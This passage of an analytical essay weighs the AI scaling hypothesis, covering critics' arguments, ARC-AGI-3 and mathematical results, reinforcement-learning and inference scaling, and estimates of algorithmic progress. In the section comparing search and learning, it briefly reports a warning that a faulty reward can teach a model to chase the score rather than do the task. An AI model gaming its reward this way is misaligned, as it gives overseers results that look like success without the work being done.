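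A fairer test would be to train models of several sizes with and without the disputed ingredient and compare their scaling curves. If the models without it catch up when given more compute, the ingredient only saves compute, and scale could have replaced it. If they level off however large they get, the ingredient was necessary. If companies multiplied their research compute and found useful ideas no faster, that would be evidence against the third reading, though useful ideas are hard to count.

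### Continual learning and sample efficiency

Learning from experience is the ingredient most often said to be missing. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the standard argument that people learn continuously as they live, while language models get their abilities from patterns in text during training. When a trained model works out how a company keeps its accounts, for example, its parameters don't change. Sutton also puts learning from experience first among the things that language models lack.

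Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would "just happen" once companies kept training large models while people used them. A later note in the essay says that research still strongly supports this, but nobody uses the approach in practice yet. If Gwern is right, adding continual learning is an engineering decision. But the prediction must be tested on a leading model before it can count as evidence for scaling.

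For now, companies give models a memory instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes when it runs out of room for text in the company's coding tool, and can search its earlier work. This may be enough for facts and decisions, but it is less clear that it works for skills, which people often can't put into words.

A related complaint is that models need far too much data. Children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, at least 10,000 times as much. Gwern answers that larger networks learn more from each example. Another answer is that pretraining replaces evolution as well as childhood, so we should compare how quickly a person and a trained model learn something new to both. Recent models do surprisingly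 well on that comparison, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show.

### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the effects of possible actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training networks to predict what comes next in an abstract description of a scene. These networks could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

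LeCun also has an answer to the puzzle about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a very large language model. On this view, children need as much data as models do, but of a richer kind. But children who are blind from birth become generally intelligent too.

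LeCun's other well-known argument is that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, the chance of making none in n tokens is (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, a model would write 10,000 tokens without a fatal mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Current models often detect their errors and go back, and they complete much longer work than the argument would allow.

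His case is stronger on vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted objects, and struggled with partly hidden ones. More reasoning hardly helped with vision. Turning down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its reliability score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

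Even so, this looks more like a weakness that companies are fixing than a permanent limit. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, was fully reliable on 30.5 per cent of the groups of visual questions. Fable 5.2 reached 62.4 per cent in November, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 90.2 per cent.

### Symbolic structure

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks approximate rules without learning them. In an early demonstration, he trained a network to copy its input, but showed it only even numbers written in binary. It then failed on odd numbers, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concludes that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and operations on them.

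Models now use symbols a great deal, but mostly ones they write themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept track of unfamiliar games in an algebraic shorthand it made up as it played. One plan began "extend8 to3". In another setup, where the model could run code, it wrote search algorithms, planners and small software libraries for particular games. When guards appeared in a maze game, it added a program for combat, and later one for moving patrols.

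Marcus could fairly call this a hybrid of networks and symbols, especially when the model relies on a separate program to run its code or check its proofs. He seems to have been right that AI needs symbols, but mostly wrong to expect that researchers would have to design much of the symbolic machinery.

### Generalising to novel problems

François Chollet objects that a system can score highly on tests by practising similar problems, whereas intelligence is the ability to deal with new ones. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, makes tests meant to measure that ability. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how things behave and then plan. People can solve every game, but when ARC Prize launched the test, every leading system scored below 1 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive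 reasoning benchmark*).

People kept that advantage for only months. In ARC Prize's published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026. By 20 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score of 99.9 per cent came from a setup that used OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long histories. It scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's announcement compares the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6, so some of that jump probably comes from the change of setup. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is probably the fairer comparison, and it is still very large.

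Memory explains most of the difference between the two scores. With OpenAI's software, the model scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and reached 62.7 per cent only at maximum effort. It could evidently work out the games, but it scored much lower when it had to rely on its own notes. This gives some support to the view that continual learning is the missing piece. ARC Prize believes a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

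The efficiency results are harder for sceptics to explain. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's software, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

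### The return of an age of research

Ilya Sutskever was one of the first believers in scaling and a co-founder of OpenAI, so people took notice when he changed his emphasis. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the online explainer *scaling laws*. In November 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said the age of research had now returned, "just with big computers". He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

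Sutskever thinks generalisation is what is missing. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He thinks the second will have the better career, and that today's models are like the first, only more so. Shortly after the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

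This is roughly the weak hypothesis, and the rapid gains of 2026 don't contradict it. But they are some evidence against his diagnosis, since ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test generalisation. His mention of "big computers" also suggests the third reading, because he expects large amounts of compute to help researchers try out new ideas.

Most researchers were sceptical at the time. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. These answers reflect opinion in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length were about six months old. Some respondents may also have taken "current approaches" to mean only larger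 pretraining runs. And respondents who doubted that scale was enough could still have believed that it was necessary.

There is also reason not to defer too much to such surveys. Gwern complained in 2020 that eminent researchers in the mid-2010s had confidently explained why neural networks would soon hit their limits, and that few had later reflected on why they were wrong.

### Mathematics

The best evidence for the scaling hypothesis comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Kelly and colleagues mention it alongside a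 September result from OpenAI, whose AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

In a smaller result, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240. In May 2022, when most people still thought language models were bad at arithmetic, Gwern suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden leap.

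A model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem, so these results show that language models do more than repeat what they have read. But people still contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

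Mathematics is also unusually favourable because a computer can check the answer. A company can run thousands of attempts, automatically discard the wrong ones and train the model on the rest. Nobody can do this with a business plan or a research agenda, because it may take years to find out whether an idea was good, and experts may still disagree.

### Ordinary work and easy questions

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to measure how well AI does this less tidy kind of work. Its researchers gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists several reasons why AI looks more capable on ordinary benchmarks than it does on such tasks. Benchmarks often consist of tasks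 that are easy to grade, they compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on them.

In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's scoring. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people.

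This is the best evidence against the idea that AGI has already arrived, and it fits Sutskever's complaint about models that excel at tests. It is weaker evidence that scaling will stall, because the best score rose by 17 points in a month, if the two rounds are comparable. The tasks also come from one organisation, whose staff set the standard and did the grading. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report fast progress on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

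*Humanity's First Exam* measures another shortcoming, inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question, changing details such as names or layout, and tested whether a model could answer every version correctly four times. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8 per cent of questions on average, and for 92.4 per cent in the best case.

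These results are less damaging than they first appear. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8 per cent of the time on single questions. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16). It managed 92.4 per cent because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time and almost always got the rest right. We also don't know whether people would do better. The human volunteers were right 90.8 per cent of the time, and they answered each question only once. The test also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four volunteers had solved and some earlier model had got wrong.

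When a model failed one version of a question, this only weakly predicted whether it would fail the others. Most of the time, it could do the task but failed on a particular picture or wording. This counts against the claim that models lack a basic ability, but such failures are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

### Whether scale was necessary or sufficient

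The successes of 2026 mainly show that scale was necessary, though people often cite them as proof that it is enough. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 per cent, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4 per cent, and Fable 5.2, the company's top public model, scored 97.7 per cent. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, and Fable 5.2 is slightly newer, but the pattern is clear. The scale needed for a given result shrinks as methods improve. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35 per cent in September, more than Claude Opus 5 scored in July.

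Progress at leading companies doesn't show that scale is enough, because they change many other things at the same time. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which suggests that its architecture was also changed so that information passes through some layers more than once. Training choices also seem to affect what a model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note based on experience of training models, larger models trained with more compute do get better, but this is less simple than people now assume.

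The strong hypothesis, taken literally, remains untested, because nobody has built a GPT-3 enlarged a million times with nothing else changed, and probably nobody will. But the specific ingredients that critics thought necessary have mostly turned out to be less so. As far as anyone has disclosed, the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 and proved the Riemann hypothesis have no built-in symbolic reasoner or separate world model of the kind LeCun proposed, and they don't update their parameters as they work. The changes that companies did make look more like improvements to a general learning method than like the brain modules DeepMind once expected to need. This makes it more likely that similar improvements will close any remaining gaps, though continual learning may be an exception.

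The people who run the leading laboratories expect AGI soon. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. He sets a high bar for AGI, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Shane Legg, another co-founder, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Both forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, so they could be right even if it takes two more inventions as well as scale. Hassabis and Legg know about unreleased models, but they also work for a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon.

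In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which matches the contrast between the proofs and Epoch's results. If this gap narrows as companies learn to train models on open-ended work, the strong hypothesis will look much more plausible. If it keeps widening while compute grows, the best candidate for the missing ingredient will be whatever lets people judge and improve their own work when nobody can tell them the right answer.

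## Scaling reinforcement learning and inference

AI does better on tasks with checkable answers partly because of how companies have used compute since late 2024. Until then, most of the growth in compute went into pretraining. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, also relied on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and on more compute for reasoning each time someone used the model. Researchers have measured how performance scales with both, though they have produced far fewer of these curves than for pretraining.

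### Learning from checked answers

In a typical procedure, the model attempts the same mathematics problem 16 times. A program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can learn any way of reasoning that leads to correct answers.

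If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their rewards all equal the group average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed in only about one group in 625. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large study of how the gains grow with compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of them to measure its pass rate. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

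R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The table below uses invented values, with R₀ at 30 per cent, A at 60 per cent, C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
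|---|---|
| 100 | 32.7% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 100,000 | 59.7% |

The last tenfold increase in compute buys 2.4 points, after the previous one bought 12.3.

A pass rate can't go above 100 per cent, so some flattening is inevitable, but the fitted ceilings were well below 100 per cent and differed between training recipes. The best recipe, which Khatri and colleagues put together from existing methods and called ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61 per cent. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Precision matters here because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different token probabilities, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the difference. Most other choices changed how fast the model approached its ceiling rather than the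 ceiling itself. When the researchers removed single components from the finished recipe, most versions still reached about the same ceiling.

These ceilings apply to one model and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also had a higher ceiling and overtook the small model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This fits Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses what the model learned in pretraining.

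Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This is impressive for reinforcement learning, which is known to be erratic, but it extrapolates a single run by a factor of two. OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of a thousand when it forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

It is also hard to see a ceiling coming. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the point where most researchers run out of compute. Before that, a formula with no ceiling works just as well:

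R = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, and each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Both formulas explained over 99 per cent of the variation on average and gave reliable forecasts for mathematics up to twice the compute they had been fitted on, but they did less well for coding and planning. At larger amounts of compute, one formula predicts that progress will stop and the other that it will continue, although it can't do so indefinitely because the pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Researchers face the same problem when estimating irreducible loss from pretraining curves, but those curves are much longer.

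### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so the simplest way to make it calculate more is to let it write more. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and ten times as many tokens take at least ten times as much. The extra text holds intermediate results and gives the model a chance to notice a mistake and go back. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the extra tokens well, so compute used for this training and compute used for inference complement each other.

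The other option is to run many attempts in parallel. If each independent attempt has probability p of success, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a success rate of 5 per cent becomes 99.4 per cent over 100 attempts. A real test mixes easy and hard problems, so the gains come more slowly. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly on a log scale between 1 in 10,000 and certainty, each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly another quarter of the problems. The share solved then rises in a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis.

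When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the correct one still has to be picked out. A program can do this for formal proofs. Where no such check exists, developers can take the most common answer, but that fails on any question the model usually gets wrong.

OpenAI's o3 provided an early measurement of how inference compute affects performance. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet's figures for an early version of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent within the test's $10,000 compute limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the failures, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. If the first run used the whole $10,000, the second would have cost about $1.7 million at the same prices. Two results are too few to establish how the score changes with compute in general.

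Newer results suggest that the value of extra reasoning depends on what limits the model. When GPT-6 Astra had only its own notes to rely on in the ARC-AGI-3 games, it needed maximum reasoning effort to reach its best score, but effort hardly mattered once software preserved its earlier reasoning. Effort also made little difference on Kelly and colleagues' easy visual questions, where more reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

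### Equal loss, unequal ability

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kaplan's December 2026 essay for Anthropic makes this comparison using OpenAI's published losses. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 42 benchmarks into a single scale, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* fixes by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic uses the same method but adds results from its own private benchmarks, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

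The losses and AECI scores below are Kaplan's figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column shows Epoch AI's public scores, rounded, where available.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

The public scores are close to Anthropic's, so the result doesn't depend on the private benchmarks. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 while the AECI score rose by 22 points. OpenAI made that gain in 11 months. Models without long reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year on the public index, and at that rate it would have taken almost four years.

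Loss misses these gains because researchers measure it on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning, and score its prediction of each token without letting it think first. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer reasoning, since o3 used a lot of both. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

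Pretraining still mattered, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher without being trained to reason at length. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Anthropic's models show the same pattern, as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 (on different text from OpenAI's) but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively.

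These are a few hand-picked models from two companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the most systematic estimate. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models under 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts the public index from this loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. The plausible range for that share is 35 to 75 per cent. The release date also stands in for everything besides loss that changed over those 18 months, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models. Still, it suggests that about half of recent progress isn't reflected in pretraining loss.

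Pretraining loss can also fall faster without a similar speedup in capabilities. 机器之心 reports that when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, Cotra and Denain found no comparable acceleration in its capability scores.

### The bitter lesson again, or a dearer one

Since 2024, companies have been scaling the two methods Sutton named, search and learning. Long reasoning and repeated attempts are a kind of search, and reinforcement learning is the field Sutton helped found. When it released o3, OpenAI reported that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues apply the bitter lesson to choosing training methods. Some methods that look best with little compute fall behind with more, so researchers should compare methods by their fitted curves rather than by early results.

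The parallel with AlphaZero is imperfect because the rules of Go score every game automatically, while people have to supply a language model's tasks and ways to check them. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that a single faulty reward can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. The method therefore scales with compute within each environment, but covering more kinds of tasks has so far taken more engineers. This fits Sutton's 2019 wording better than his later demand that methods shouldn't scale with human input. If models learn to build good environments themselves, this objection will mostly disappear.

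Toby Ord accepts that the gains are real but thinks they require far more compute than those from pretraining. In pretraining, every token comes with a right answer. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens and then receive only a pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information. At a pretraining loss of 2, a token of ordinary text carries about 2.9 bits, so pretraining provides roughly 29,000 times as much information per token. From the charts OpenAI published with o1, Ord estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

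Counting bits overstates the difference, because most of the information in web text is about things nobody needs the model to know. One bit about whether a proof works may be as useful as thousands of bits about how a stranger phrased a product review. But Ord is right that returns diminish steeply, and the curves of Khatri and colleagues support this.

Another drawback of inference is that its cost recurs with every answer. If a company spends an extra $100 million on training and then answers 10 billion questions, the training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If it instead gets the same improvement by letting the model reason 100 times longer, an answer that used to cost one cent costs a dollar, and the total bill rises by $9.9 billion. Companies can reduce this cost by using long reasoning only for questions that are worth it, or by training the next model on the best results,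 as AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches. But Ord's point seems to me decisive against relying on inference alone for everyday use by a billion people.

Ord also expects these gains to run out sooner. DeepSeek used only 3.75 per cent as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on pretraining. A company starting from that ratio can multiply its reinforcement learning compute by 27 before it equals pretraining compute. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold with each generation of models, as it did from o1 to o3, the two will be equal in less than two generations. After that, it can grow only as fast as the whole training budget. In 2026, Ord thought that about a tenfold increase was left before the two were equal, with perhaps another tenfold after that. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

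Progress did not slow in 2026, at least on the AECI. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, 27 points above o3 after 19 months, or about 17 points a year. But its pretraining loss was also lower, at 0.761 compared with 0.902 for o3. Pretraining, which Ord had described as making markedly little progress since GPT-4, had started to contribute again, so the 2026 results don't show that reinforcement learning can keep up the pace by itself.

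The benchmarks may also overstate the gains from the new methods. Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that companies can check and care enough about to train. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Expensive first, then cheap

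High inference costs might make the arrival of very capable AI more gradual. If a model's ability depends on the logarithm of its training compute plus the logarithm of its inference compute, giving today's model 100 times the usual inference compute shows roughly what a later model, trained with more compute, will do cheaply. A dangerous ability would first appear in a few expensive runs, leaving time to prepare before anyone can use it a million times a day. If the first AGI needs thousands of dollars of compute per task, its owner also can't run many copies at once.

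The o3 result fits the first half of this pattern, and prices do tend to fall afterwards, but the warning period can be short. On ARC-AGI-3, a lightweight Google model passed the score of a top Claude model after only about two months. Models that are expensive to run can also work quickly. If a person thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day, a month of thought is a little under a million tokens, which a model writing 100 tokens a second produces in under three hours.

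Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. No amount of reasoning would have let GPT-2 solve competition mathematics. Extra inference can give an early view of abilities that a model already has in weak form, but not of abilities it lacks entirely. Someone also has to pay for that inference, so a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities at the usual level of spending will miss what a user who spends more could get out of it.

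The preview also depends on the next model being a scaled-up version of the current one. If long, expensive reasoning led to the much more efficient way of learning that Ord thinks must exist, every costly demonstration would become cheap at once.

Reasoning models are a mild example of a new method breaking a trend. After September 2024, the leading score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without long reasoning. Progress has been nearly linear since then, but nobody could have predicted the speedup from a pretraining curve.

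## Compute, algorithms and data: which inputs drive progress and how long they can grow

Reasoning models sped up progress partly by changing how companies used their compute, so growth in the number of chips can't explain the whole trend. To judge whether the trend will continue, we need to know how much of the past improvement came from more hardware, how much from better methods and data, and how long each can keep growing.

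### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and algorithms in a single measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains a new model with four times as much physical compute as its last one, and its improved algorithms need a third of the compute to reach the same performance. Its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. With the old algorithms, the company would have needed 12 times the last model's physical compute to get the same result.

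"Algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because the efficiency gain includes anything that saves compute, such as cleaner training data. Multiplying compute by the efficiency gain also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Much of the recent research on the subject examines how wrong that assumption is.

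### The 2024 estimate

The best-known measurement comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more effective every year:

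N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h even if physical compute stays the same.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute contributed a little under two-thirds of that growth.

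Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near that large. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Three studies from 2025 gave central estimates of 3-fold, 6-fold and 16-fold growth a year, with very wide margins. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and acknowledges that this guess could easily change.

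### Gains that grow with scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year seems too fast for what has visibly changed. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models are rather similar in design.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They trained small transformers, swapped components for older versions and measured how much extra compute each swap required. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before it. The measured figure was only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlap.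 Even after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. A difference in slope has a large effect. Suppose the reducible loss is k₁ × C^(−a) for the old method and k₂ × C^(−b) for the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs:

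C_old = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

The efficiency gain, C_old/C, therefore grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). If the slopes are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. With invented slopes of 0.05 and 0.06, it grows as C^0.2. An innovation that cuts compute by a third in a small run (a gain of 1.5) would then have a gain of about 24 in a run a million times larger.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

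| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger than that total. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that network design shifts the curve without changing its slope, but they based this on comparisons of recurrent networks, before the transformer was in wide use.

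I trust the direction of this result much more than the numbers. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in either slope would change the figure of 352 enormously. The LSTMs may also have underperformed, since nobody has spent years learning how to tune large ones.

Because of scale dependence, the measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this doubles efficiency at any scale. If companies train ever larger models of this kind, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases, but there is no progress relative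 to an ordinary transformer, since the gain stays twofold.

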